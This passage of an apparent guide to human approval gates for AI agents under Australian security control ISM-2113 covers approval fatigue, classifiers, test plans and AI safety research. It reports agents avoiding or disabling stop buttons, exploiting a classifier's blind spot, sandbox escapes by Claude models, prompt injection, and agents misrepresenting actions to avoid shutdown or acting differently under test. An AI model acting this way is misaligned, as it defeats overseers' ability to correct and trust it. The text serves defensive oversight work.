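| 33 seconds | 11 hours | 1 hour 6 minutes |
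| 90 seconds | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| 20 minutes | 400 hours | 40 hours |

Over an eight-hour day, 1,200 requests arrive at an average of one every 24 seconds. If each takes 90 seconds to review, four reviewers would be busy almost constantly, and a queue would form whenever requests came in a burst. A single reviewer would have to either let most requests lapse or spend only 24 seconds on each. She would be under pressure to read faster, because requesters complain about lapsed requests but rarely about quick approvals.

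Requiring approval for fewer actions helps only if the dangerous ones still need approval. Suppose, again with invented figures, that six of the 1,200 requests are bad, and that reviewers catch 15 per cent of bad requests when rushed and 75 per cent when unhurried. Rushed reviewers would catch an average of 0.9 of the six. If the department cuts the requests to 120 and five of the bad ones are still among them, unhurried reviewers would catch an average of 3.75. If only one bad request is still among them, they would catch an average of 0.75, slightly fewer than the rushed reviewers did, because the other five would go through without review.

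### Ways to keep people attentive

The department's first remedy is to require approval for fewer actions by using safer tools and bans where it can. It can also make several changes to how people review the remaining requests.

#### Grouped requests

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. This suggests that people think harder about a whole piece of work than about one command. But users also reject plans because they want a different design, so caution doesn't explain the whole gap.

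Grouping requests works best when they are similar. If 40 staff need the same software licence, one request listing 40 names is easier to judge than 40 separate ones, and a name from the wrong branch stands out. The screen should list unusual items at the top and let the approver remove an item without refusing the rest. Grouping unrelated actions is more dangerous, because the approver could miss a payment to a new account listed as item 31 of 50. Exceptionally serious actions should always be requested separately.

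#### Automated screening first

Software can check requests before a person sees them. The department's list of banned and allowed actions already covers the simple cases, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that such rules become a burden to maintain if they divide actions too finely.

A classifier can catch many bad actions that fixed rules miss. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that people had approved. It missed 116 others, and inattentive people refused only 6 of those. Adding them as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A person who sees ten requests a day instead of hundreds might do better, but Yan's results are a reason not to count on it.

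In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, which would be about five a day out of 1,200. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic checking is better than constant confirmations, but points out that missing 11 per cent of dangerous commands still leaves a gap. He worries most about prompt injection, where an attacker can keep trying different wordings.

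Under ISM-2113, a classifier cannot replace the approver for sensitive or high-impact actions. Anthropic's auto mode lets actions run when its classifier rates them as safe, so a department that relies on auto mode alone for gated actions does not comply. Departments can easily miss this because auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, and in October the company announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its apps. Administrators can turn auto mode off, or a department can leave it on for ungated actions while its own gateway holds gated actions for approval.

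A "low risk" label from the classifier can reintroduce automation bias. Hossain and colleagues deliberately showed no verdict on their screen, so volunteers had to compare the consequence with the user's instructions themselves. It is safer to show the approver the specific risks the classifier flags, such as "this bank account is new", and to show nothing when it flags none.

#### Rotation and daily limits

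The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study supports keeping reviewers' turns short. If three people share 120 requests a day, each gets 40, fewer than the 50 prompts at which Anthropic measured the lower rate. The 50-prompt figure comes from one study of coding prompts, so it is a starting point for setting a limit and may not apply elsewhere. None of these experiments tested rotating reviewers.

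Rotation also has a drawback. A reviewer who handles all of a supplier's invoices may recognise an odd one that a colleague on a two-hour shift would approve. The department could rotate people through simple, high-volume requests and keep a regular reviewer for payments.

#### Planted test requests

The department can occasionally insert a request that the approver should refuse, much as security teams send staff fake phishing emails. The gateway has to mark the request as a test internally and never carry it out, even if the approver accepts it. The department can learn from these tests whether people are reading the requests, which it can't tell from a log full of approvals, and approvers get some practice at refusing.

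Their effect may not last long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, but it suggests that one test a year will do little to keep people attentive. Feedback looks more promising. Participants resolved 28 per cent of hidden errors in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results, although practice could also explain the improvement.

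Approvers should know that tests exist, or the first one will feel like a trap. Tests must also resemble real attacks, because if every planted request contains an absurd sum, staff will learn to look for absurd sums. Worse, an approver may dismiss a real attack as a test, so approvers should report every suspicious request the same way.

#### Auditing the approvers

IMDA calls for regular audits of whether human oversight is still effective and suggests three indicators: how often people reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate), how long they take to respond, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

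Each indicator can mislead. A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, as IMDA notes, but it may also mean that the agent rarely proposes anything wrong. An approver can leave a request open for ten minutes without reviewing it. A reviewer who refuses three times as many requests as her colleagues may be the only one reading them. The indicators are more useful when the department also plants test requests to which it knows the right answer. For example, if a reviewer approves requests in four seconds but catches every test, her speed does not indicate carelessness.

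If managers reward a high refusal rate, approvers will refuse good requests to meet it. A long queue and short reading times usually mean that the department needs fewer requests or more reviewers, and blaming the approver will not fix either problem. IMDA also recommends training approvers to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, which gives them something specific to look for.

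### Whether approval becomes a formality

Some practitioners think all of this is an attempt to rescue a control that has already failed. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* treats Anthropic's 93 per cent approval rate as confirmation and discusses what happens once people "stop pretending the human-in-the-loop is functioning as designed". On this view, an approval gate makes a department feel protected and gives it somebody to blame, but bad actions go through almost as easily as before. Yan's finding that people felt in control even when they blocked the least supports the claim that the gate makes a department feel protected.

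In their second experiment, which involved no human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block every action that it classified as forbidden or could not assess. This gate reduced the number of attack runs in which one agent carried out unauthorised actions from 52 of 120 to 6. The agent still completed 100 harmless tasks, compared with 104 without the gate. If software can do this well, human approval may seem like unnecessary work.

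The best reply is that most of the discouraging evidence is about frequent prompts for mostly routine actions, where the person has a few seconds and can consult only the screen. Before approving an $80,000 payment, the reviewer in accounts can phone the supplier and the storeroom and get information that neither the agent nor a classifier had. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, in the same article that reports how badly its testers did.

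This reply is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it by following trained officials who receive a handful of serious requests a day, have time to investigate them, and see a bad one perhaps twice a year. Seeing so few bad requests could make officials less watchful, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk when violations are rare. The reply also doesn't apply to a department that requires approval for 1,200 actions a day and counts this as human oversight.

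A department can plant bad requests and measure how many its own approvers catch, so it doesn't have to wait for researchers to settle the question. If approvers catch most of them, the gate is useful. If they still catch only one in ten after the department has improved its approval requests and sent fewer of them, the gate is mainly delaying good requests, and the department should instead ban the action or put a fixed limit on it.

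## Testing and documenting the control

Planted requests measure how well the approvers check, but an assessor judging ISM-2113 has to find out whether the AI application can take a sensitive or high-impact action that nobody has approved. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for security assurance* (2026), even in-house assessors should be independent of the system. The engineer who built the department's gateway therefore shouldn't assess it.

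### How an assessor reaches a result

IRAP assessors follow the Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP Common Assessment Framework* (2025). They examine documents, settings and records, interview staff, and test the control to compare what happens with what should happen. On the help desk, an assessor might read the design and find that the agent's machine holds a password for the staff directory. That finding shows which test to run first, but doesn't settle the result. The framework replaced the directorate's *Assessment Process Guide* (2022), which separated a review of the design from a review of the control in operation. This is still a sensible order of work.

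The framework has four grades of evidence. Applied to the help-desk gate, they look like this:

| Grade | Evidence that the gate holds changes to account rights |
|---|---|
| Poor | The security plan states it, or the team leader confirms it in an interview |
| Fair | The vendor sends a screenshot of the gateway's rules |
| Good | The assessor reads the rules in the live gateway |
| Excellent | The assessor sends a request without approval and sees that the account doesn't change |

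Assessors should aim for the best evidence available. For ISM-2113 that is usually a test, because sending a request takes a few minutes.

One of the framework's examples resembles a common fault in approval gates. An organisation has blocked the old browser Internet Explorer 11, and clicking its icon shows a message saying so. The assessor then tries to open the browser through the Control Panel, and it runs, so the control is rated "ineffective". By the same reasoning, a confirmation box in the agent's chat window is not enough if the agent can change the directory through a script.

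Assessors must write a justification for every result. For ISM-2113, the results could apply as follows:

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Effective | The gate holds every kind of sensitive or high-impact action, by every route the assessor tried |
| Ineffective | The gate holds changes of rights, but the agent can email a staff list to an outside address |
| Alternate control | The agent has no approval setting, but the finance system holds each payment until a person releases it |
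| Not applicable | The application only returns text, and the assessor has confirmed that it has no tools |
| Not implemented | The department has accepted the risk of letting an agent disconnect servers at night, without an adequate substitute |
| No visibility | The supplier won't permit tests or show its settings |

Marking a control "not applicable" requires proof. In the framework's example, a control on the scripting tool PowerShell doesn't apply because the system doesn't have PowerShell, and the assessor confirms this with a technical check, an interview and the list of allowed programs. A department can't mark a control "not applicable" just because its agent has never tried to make a payment.

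A department that uses an alternate control should document what it is, why it is justified, how staff monitor it and any resulting limits on using the system. If a senior officer has accepted the risk and there is no adequate substitute, the control counts as "not implemented", however good the reasons for accepting the risk. A gateway the department plans to install next quarter also counts as "not implemented", because assessors judge only what is already in place.

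Assessors start with the latest edition of the ISM, and if a newer one comes out before they finish testing the controls, they must also assess the differences. They may never be more than one edition behind. An assessor who began in August 2026 with the June wording of ISM-2113 and finished testing in November would also have had to check the September wording. If the work had continued past 3 December, the assessor would have had to switch to the December edition.

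### The evidence to collect

The department can save everybody time by keeping five records from the day the agent starts work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for cyber security documentation* (2026) describes plans that can hold most of them.

| Record | What it should contain | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list of actions | Each action the agent can take, whether the department bans, gates or allows it, the reason, and who approved the decision | Annex to the system security plan |
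| Gate configuration | The rules, time limits and software version in use | Baseline under the change and configuration management plan |
| Approver roster | Names, the actions and amounts each person may approve, and start and end dates | Access records |
| Approval log | Every proposal, approval, refusal and lapsed request, with its result | Central event log |
| Changes to the list | The old and new entries, the reason, who approved the change, and the tests that followed | Change records |

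The list should include the actions that don't need approval, because the assessor has to judge whether the department left something out. A quick check is to compare the list with the agent register under ISM-2135. If a tool is in the register but not on the list, nobody has decided whether it needs a gate.

The documentation should include past versions of the roster. If a deputy approved a payment in March and left in May, the current roster won't show whether she had the authority in March. The record of changes can also reveal that somebody removed a gate because the queue was too long.

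Under the Australian Signals Directorate's general controls for event logs, the department should protect the log from modification and deletion (ISM-1815) and keep it searchable for at least 12 months (ISM-1988). Under ISM-0585, each entry includes the time, the user or process, the file, a description of the event and the equipment involved. These details would show that the team leader approved something at 2.10 pm, but perhaps not which account or role was in the request, so the department also has to record the exact tool call and what the approver saw.

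The Australian Signals Directorate's control ISM-2123 calls for securely deleting all prompts and outputs of a chat session when someone removes the session from the application. If the only record of an approval is a click in the chat window, an officer who deletes old chats may accidentally erase it. The approval record should be in the central log, separate from the chat.

A supplier's own approval history is not enough either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) added ISM-2125, under which organisations independently log a service provider's access to their systems so that the provider cannot alter the record. If a supplier hosts the agent, the department can compare its own log with the supplier's.

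Assessors should look for historical evidence rather than an example prepared for the assessment. Five tidy records dated the week before the visit would be weak evidence that the department has run the gate properly all year.

### A test plan

The help-desk department could use the plan below. Its time limits and request details come from the earlier example, in which a request waits for 30 minutes.

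| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Sends one call of each gated kind and leaves it unanswered | The gateway logs every call, and nothing changes in the target systems |
| Changed parameter | Gets approval for laptop L-2093, then sends the call for L-2098 under the same request number | The gateway refuses it and asks for a new approval |
| Expired request | Waits 31 minutes, then has an approver press "Approve" | The request is already closed, and the log shows the late answer |
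| Withdrawn authority | Removes a deputy from the roster while she is still signed in, then has her approve a request | The gateway ignores her answer |
| Logs alone | Picks a change of rights from several months ago and traces it without asking anyone | The logs show the requester, the exact call, the approver, the times and the result |
| Another route | Tries to change the directory directly with the agent's account, then through any older script | The directory refuses both attempts |
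| Valid approval | Has an approver press "Approve" twice on a harmless request | The action happens exactly once |

The last test detects a broken gate that refuses everything, since such a gate would pass most of the others. ISM-2062 similarly calls for software tests that cover both positive and negative cases.

Testers should send calls straight to the gateway under the agent's identity, rather than rely on the agent to make them. If a tester instead lodges a ticket asking for administrator rights, the agent might decline or suggest a safer fix, and the gateway would go untested because no call reached it. After testing the gateway directly, testers can run a separate round with the real agent, including tickets with hidden instructions, to check whether the whole arrangement works.

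The assessor should choose the action for the log test, and choose it from the directory's own history. The gateway's log contains only actions that went through the gateway, so starting there would miss the most serious failures, in which an action bypassed it.

Some of these tests could do damage on a live system if the gate fails, so the department can use a dummy account with no access and a dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to the department. It can run riskier tests on a copy, but then somebody has to confirm that the copy and the live gateway have the same rules, because otherwise the results may not apply to the live gateway.

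If a test fails, the assessor describes the weakness and recommends a remedy but does not design it. For example, the assessor might recommend that the directory accept the agent's changes only through the gate, without naming a product to buy. The system owner then tracks the repair in a plan of action and milestones.

### How much testing shows

A gate that passes every test may still fail sometimes. Suppose it fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* tests with no failures, the department can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

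The last column applies this to the help desk's 10,000 proposed changes of rights a year.

| Trials with no failures | Failure rate is below about | Unapproved changes a year could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 500 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. If it were 5 per cent, 60 trials in a row without a failure would happen a little less than one time in twenty. After a failure and a repair, the count has to start again from zero. A team that keeps running sets of 60 until one has no failures has not shown that the rate is below 5 per cent.

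The rule assumes that trials are independent. This assumption is least safe when the pause depends on the model, as with an instruction in a prompt, which is also when the rule matters most. If a tester runs ten ticket wordings thirty times each, and the wording determines whether the agent asks for approval, the 300 trials provide little more information than ten would. The limit is then about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. (The 3/*n* shortcut, which is less accurate for small numbers, gives 30 per cent.) Earlier trials may also affect how an agent with a memory behaves in later ones. And if the supplier updates the model halfway through, the first 150 trials will have tested a version that is no longer in use.

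Attackers are a further problem because they choose tickets deliberately, not at random. If an agent fails on one wording in a thousand, an attacker who finds that wording can make it fail every time.

Repeating a test reveals much less when a gateway written in ordinary code applies the rule. Sending the same call 300 times will nearly always produce the same answer, so testers learn more by varying the tools, routes and parameters. Timing faults, such as two copies of the gateway carrying out the same approval, are an exception because they may appear only after many attempts.

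The 3/*n* rule works best on past records. An assessor could draw 300 changes to rights at random from last year's 10,000 and check each for a valid approval. If all 300 have one, fewer than about 1 per cent of the year's changes lacked approval. If the logs are structured well enough, a script can check all 10,000, so no estimate is needed.

### Measures to watch while the agent runs

The Australian Signals Directorate makes the chief information security officer responsible for security metrics (ISM-0724) but doesn't specify any for approval gates. Four metrics would suit the help desk. The values below are invented, and a department should set its own using data from the first few months of operation.

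| Measure | Usual value | Warning value |
|---|---|---|
| Gated actions with no matching approval | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal rate over two weeks | 6% | Below 2% or above 15% |
| Median time from opening a request to deciding | 70 seconds | Below 20 seconds or above 5 minutes |
| Planted bad requests caught | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 or fewer |

The first measure comes from comparing the directory's record of changes with the gateway's approvals, preferably every day. Any mismatch means the agent has bypassed the gate or the log is incomplete, and the department should stop the agent's changes until it knows which.

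The other warnings call for investigation. Refusal rates and decision times can mislead on their own, but if both fall along with the catch rate, approvers have probably stopped reading the proposals. If the refusal rate suddenly triples, the cause may be a model update or an attack that has made the proposals worse, rather than a change in how approvers decide.

Planted requests are few, so their results are imprecise. Even if approvers catch 20 out of 20, their true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Five planted requests each are too few for a useful comparison of two approvers.

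### Behaviour baselines

ISM-2114, the control immediately after ISM-2113, calls for baselines of "expected behaviour and performance" for AI applications and for monitoring to detect unexpected deviations. The Australian Signals Directorate doesn't specify what to measure or how large a deviation must be to matter.

For the help-desk agent, a baseline might be forty proposed changes to access rights a day, three tool calls per ticket, and almost no activity after 7 pm. If the agent proposes ninety changes one morning, somebody should find out why, even if the team leader has refused all the bad ones. Baselines also cover actions that need no approval. Looking up one colleague's laptop is harmless, but an agent that looks up 3,000 colleagues' laptops overnight may be collecting a staff list for an attacker.

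A baseline doesn't block any actions, so meeting ISM-2114 can't make up for a missing gate. It can also produce false alarms, for instance when sixty graduates start work on the same day. And if the department recalculates the baseline each month from the previous month's data, an agent whose proposals rise by 10 per cent a month will more than triple them in a year and never look unusual. The department can avoid this by also comparing the agent's activity with the original baseline from the acceptance tests.

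### When to test again

The Australian Signals Directorate lists events that may call for further risk management, including major architectural changes, new threats and the discovery that a control works less well than planned. Much smaller changes can matter for an agent.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, or an update by the supplier | The agent's behaviour on ordinary and hostile tickets, and the baseline. If the pause depends on the model, the whole plan. |
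| New tool, or a new version of one | The rating of each function, then the no-approval and other-route tests for that tool |
| New permission | What the agent's account can now do directly, without the gateway |
| New gateway rules or software | The whole plan |
| New approver or deputy | The limits on that person's authority |
| Approver leaves | The withdrawn-authority test |

A new permission is the easiest of these changes to miss, because the administrator who grants it may not know that an agent uses the account. The department can add a check of the agent register to its process for changing access, so that any change to an agent's account prompts a retest.

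Suppliers of hosted models may change them without notice. The contract should require notice, and running the same short set of test tickets every night can reveal a change the supplier didn't announce.

The Australian Signals Directorate calls for vulnerability assessments and penetration tests at least every six months under ISM-2118, as well as before a system or a significant change goes live. Until September 2026 the interval was a year. The department can easily run the gate's test plan at the same time, and the penetration testers can look for ways around the gate that the department's own tests don't cover.

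When a system changes after an IRAP assessor has reported on it, the assessor identifies what is different, works out which earlier findings it affects, and may write an addendum or a report on the differences alone instead of repeating the full assessment. If the agent were given a new purchasing tool, the assessor would reopen the finding on ISM-2113 even if the gateway hadn't changed, because the agent could now take an action that the original tests didn't cover.

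## How approval gates differ from human-in-the-loop advice in AI safety research

An assessor can check in a few minutes whether the help-desk agent's request gets past the gateway. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, also recommend keeping a human in the loop. But many of them focus on what an agent learns or how it tends to behave, which an assessor can't determine from a gateway's settings. A supplier can therefore cite this research in good faith for a product that doesn't comply with ISM-2113, and a department can comply with ISM-2113 but still have the problems the researchers were trying to solve.

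### What researchers mean by human oversight

#### Blocking dangerous actions during training

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards for good results. It may have to make a dangerous mistake before it learns to avoid it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person could step in before the system made such a mistake.

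They trained agents to play three Atari video games and defined certain events as catastrophes. In Pong, for example, a catastrophe occurred when the agent's paddle went near the bottom of the screen. For the first four and a half hours, one author watched every frame of a slowed-down game, blocked each catastrophic move, replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. They then trained a classifier to imitate these decisions and take over the blocking.

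In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier had failed because the agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment, and after 16 million frames the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where the classifier didn't detect the danger.

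The team also trained agents with penalties but no blocking, and those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the network gradually forgot how bad a catastrophe was and had to cause another to relearn it. These were small networks playing simple games, so the rates don't apply to today's language models. But the comparison was early evidence for putting the block outside the agent.

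Blocking took a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the seconds a person needs per observation, the observations per catastrophe, and the catastrophes needed to train the classifier. For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once an agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 showed a catastrophe. At that rate, training the classifier would have taken 110 days.

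The arrangement resembles an approval gate because the person could stop a move before it had any effect. The 2017 paper also suggested a version in which software blocks only unfamiliar actions and a person judges them later. In the last step of the paper's method, a classifier replaces the person. That step resembles Anthropic's auto mode and fails ISM-2113 for the same reason.

#### Accepting interruption

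A stop button is easy to build, but an agent may learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses this problem and gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Leaving timing aside, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors even though its designers wanted the boxes brought in. In a worse case, an agent might disable the button.

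Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it eventually learns, so that it acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Two standard methods estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and after every step they adjust the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses *r* + γ × (the estimated value of the best next action).
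- Sarsa uses *r* + γ × (the estimated value of the next action the agent actually takes).

Here *r* is the reward the agent just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An interruption changes what the agent actually does next, so it distorts Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong corrected Sarsa by having it use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

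Their proofs require that the button not be certain to work while the agent is learning, which would be unacceptable in an approval gate. The chance that it works starts below 100 per cent and rises towards it, because an agent that people always stop in the same place may never learn what to do there. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers mostly use these methods when they train language models by reinforcement learning, so the 2016 result doesn't guarantee anything about a help-desk agent.

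The warehouse problem can still arise with an approval gate. Suppose a supplier trains its agent to close as many tickets as possible, and approval requests often lapse. The agent may learn to prefer actions that need no approval. That is good if the agent installs a program from the approved catalogue instead of proposing administrator rights, but not if it tells the contractor to borrow a colleague's login. The department should ask its supplier whether refusals and lapsed requests affect the agent's training.

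In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats the problem as one part of corrigibility, meaning that an advanced agent lets its creators correct what they see as their mistakes in building it. Developers now try to train corrigibility into their models.

#### Approval and shutdown in products

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, discusses oversight of agents that people already use. In its example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Several parties could have prevented this. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have blocked unapproved purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

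Shavit and colleagues recommend approval for decisions that are too important to get wrong even rarely, such as a large irreversible payment. They also suggest that agents "time out" periodically until a person reauthorises them, which limits unsupervised work even when no single action needs approval. The user should always be able to shut down the agent and any helpers it has started, and the agent should prepare for this in advance. For example, if it has invited two of five people to a meeting, a script should be ready to tell those two that the meeting may not happen.

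These recommendations are close to those in the government manuals. One of the paper's open questions was how to give users enough context before they approve an action, and the Australian Signals Directorate's four items for the approval screen are a partial answer. Another was whether a minimum review time, which the ISM doesn't set, would prevent rubber-stamping.

#### The user as approver

Engineers have ranked levels of automation for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named after the user's role, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

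"Approver" is the fourth of the five levels of autonomy, so an agent that needs people only for approvals is highly autonomous. The help-desk agent plans its own work, chooses its tools and closes most tickets without help, even though a few of its actions need approval. ARC, which uses the five levels to rate agents' risks, calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

Later summaries of the fourth level differ on when the agent must involve the user. In ARC, the agent does so when it needs approval "in specified risk scenarios". In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, it has to do so only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve. An agent of that second kind could make the contractor an administrator without asking, because it met no such obstacle. Feng and colleagues also define a user as the human or AI that makes the initial request, so the "approver" might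 be another agent. A supplier's claim that its product is at level 4 is therefore not evidence that the product complies with ISM-2113.

### Models trained to ask first

The main alternative to an approval gate is to train the model to ask before it does something consequential. Shavit and colleagues suggest training agents to recognise when they are unsure what the user wants and ask for clarification. They also suggest that agents should have sensible default assumptions, such as that users would prefer them not to spend money, and should choose the least disruptive way to reach a goal.

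Unlike an instruction in a prompt, a trained habit doesn't disappear when a program compresses the agent's working text, but it still depends entirely on the model to apply it. The habit is most useful in cases that no rule covers, such as the laptop that controls the door locks. In that case, a well-trained agent that had read the note might stop and ask. The habit can also apply to advice, drafts and plans, which never reach a gateway as tool calls. However, Shavit and colleagues warn that asking too often makes an agent harder to use and can intrude on people's privacy.

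#### What OpenAI wants its models to do

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and that they should also remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

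The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old one. Several changes bear on approval:

- GPT, OpenAI's model, should actively support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and report signs that oversight has been compromised.
- It should check with users when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection.
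- It should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly.
- It should treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test, unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise.

Users can also now override the principle that GPT should control and communicate its side effects, which used to be a root-level rule and is now a user-level one. The practical difference may be small, because users could already authorise many side effects, but Mowshowitz regrets the change. On the help desk, an officer in a hurry could tell the agent not to worry about side effects, but he couldn't change the gateway's rules.

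The Model Spec also differs from approval gates in that GPT normally asks the user who made a request whether it is wise, rather than an independent approver such as the team leader.

#### How well trained habits hold

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters. A department therefore shouldn't treat the Model Spec as a description of how the product will behave.

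Anthropic has published figures on a related behaviour, staying within set limits. It tested its models in a sandbox (an isolated environment) deliberately left with gaps that a model could exploit. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

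Such a large improvement is a good reason not to dismiss trained habits. But 3.1 per cent is still about one scenario in 32, far too often for a control on payments or administrator rights. The rate doesn't carry over directly to a help desk, where the agent may have fewer chances to exceed its limits, or attackers may create more. And the test measured whether models stayed within limits, not whether they asked a person first.

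### The differences point by point

The table compares an approval gate with a model trained to ask.

| Question | Approval gate under ISM-2113 | Model trained to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when to stop? | People, before the agent starts work | The model, case by case |
| What makes the agent stop? | Software that holds the request | A tendency learned in training |
| What does it cover? | Each sensitive or high-impact action | Potentially everything the model does |
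| Which failures is it for? | Mainly mistakes and manipulation | Mistakes, misunderstood intentions and, in some research, a model with aims of its own |
| How can an outsider check it? | Send a request without approval and see whether anything changes | Run many trials and estimate how often the model asks |

#### Deciding when to stop

Under the six-agency guidance, people set the approval triggers in advance, so they have to foresee each danger. In the Atari experiments, the person didn't need a list of triggers because they could judge each move from what was on the screen. That worked only because the person watched every frame, and no department could staff that level of review for 60,000 tool calls a day.

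#### One action or the whole of an agent's conduct

An approval gate lets a person stop an action just before it happens, which is too late to prevent some harms. Saunders and colleagues tested only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a person can prevent at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong often isn't locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

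Similarly, suppose the help-desk agent recommends a poor design for the department's new staff directory in March, and managers adopt it. In June, the team leader can refuse a change to someone's access rights, but that won't fix the design. A model that had been careful throughout might have pointed out the weakness in March.

#### Mistakes, attackers and models with aims of their own

Much of the research on interruption starts from the concern that an agent might resist correction because correction would prevent it from reaching its goal. Government manuals are mostly about mistakes, excessive access and attackers, but in the six-agency guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown, or may conceal vulnerabilities that it should report.

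A gate gives some protection whether an agent misreads an invoice, follows an attacker's instructions or pursues an aim of its own, because it holds an $80,000 payment in each case. But a model with its own aims might behave well for months to gain wider access, or learn which kinds of request the team leader usually approves. Each request could look reasonable by itself, so the department would need monitoring to look for a pattern across many requests, rather than relying on the person answering one of them.

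#### Checking from outside

An assessor can test a gateway without running the model, but has to run the model to test whether it habitually asks for approval, and the model may recognise the test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can change their behaviour during evaluations. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. An assessor who sees an agent ask for approval before every risky action in a test therefore can't be sure that it would do so in real use.

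Public documents help a little because anyone can compare a GPT model's behaviour with the Model Spec, but OpenAI decides the spec's contents and can revise them. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which an independent body would issue to an agent's developer to tell other developers and agents how the agent behaves. A certificate could help a department choose a product but, like a vendor's IRAP report, it would not cover the department's own settings.

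### When people cannot judge the proposal

An approval gate depends on someone who can tell a good proposal from a bad one, which may become harder as agents become more capable. Shavit and colleagues ask how a company can ensure that users understand the implications of what they approve. They note that an agent's written reasoning can run to thousands of words per action, and that the model may not have relied on that reasoning. Asking the agent to justify itself afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because it may invent a plausible explanation.

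Suppose an agent proposes a 4,000-line change to the software that calculates pensions. The approval screen correctly shows the action, the target, that no data leaves the system, and the expected consequence that calculations will run faster. The approver understands all four items but still can't tell whether one line underpays some widows by $30 a month. This isn't approval fatigue, since she could miss the fault even if this were her only request that day and she spent all afternoon on it.

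The objection applies to some gated actions much more than others. However capable the agent is, a person can still check whether a contractor needs administrator rights, or whether the department owes a supplier $80,000, which depends on an order, a delivery and a bank account. The objection is strongest for software, network settings and long technical plans, where the agent may know more than anyone available to review its work. Shavit and colleagues expect that people may lose expertise in tasks they hand over entirely to agents, which could strengthen the objection over time.

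Training the model to ask may produce a better question, but it doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to understand the question well enough to answer it.

Security agencies would respond by limiting the damage a mistaken approval can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend overlapping layers of controls, isolation, gradual increases in autonomy, and ways to return to a version known to work. For the pension software, the department could run the old and new versions side by side on a copy of last month's data. If 12 of 300,000 payments differ, a pensions officer can examine those 12 without reading any code. The department can then start using the new version for a small group of pensioners and keep the old one ready.

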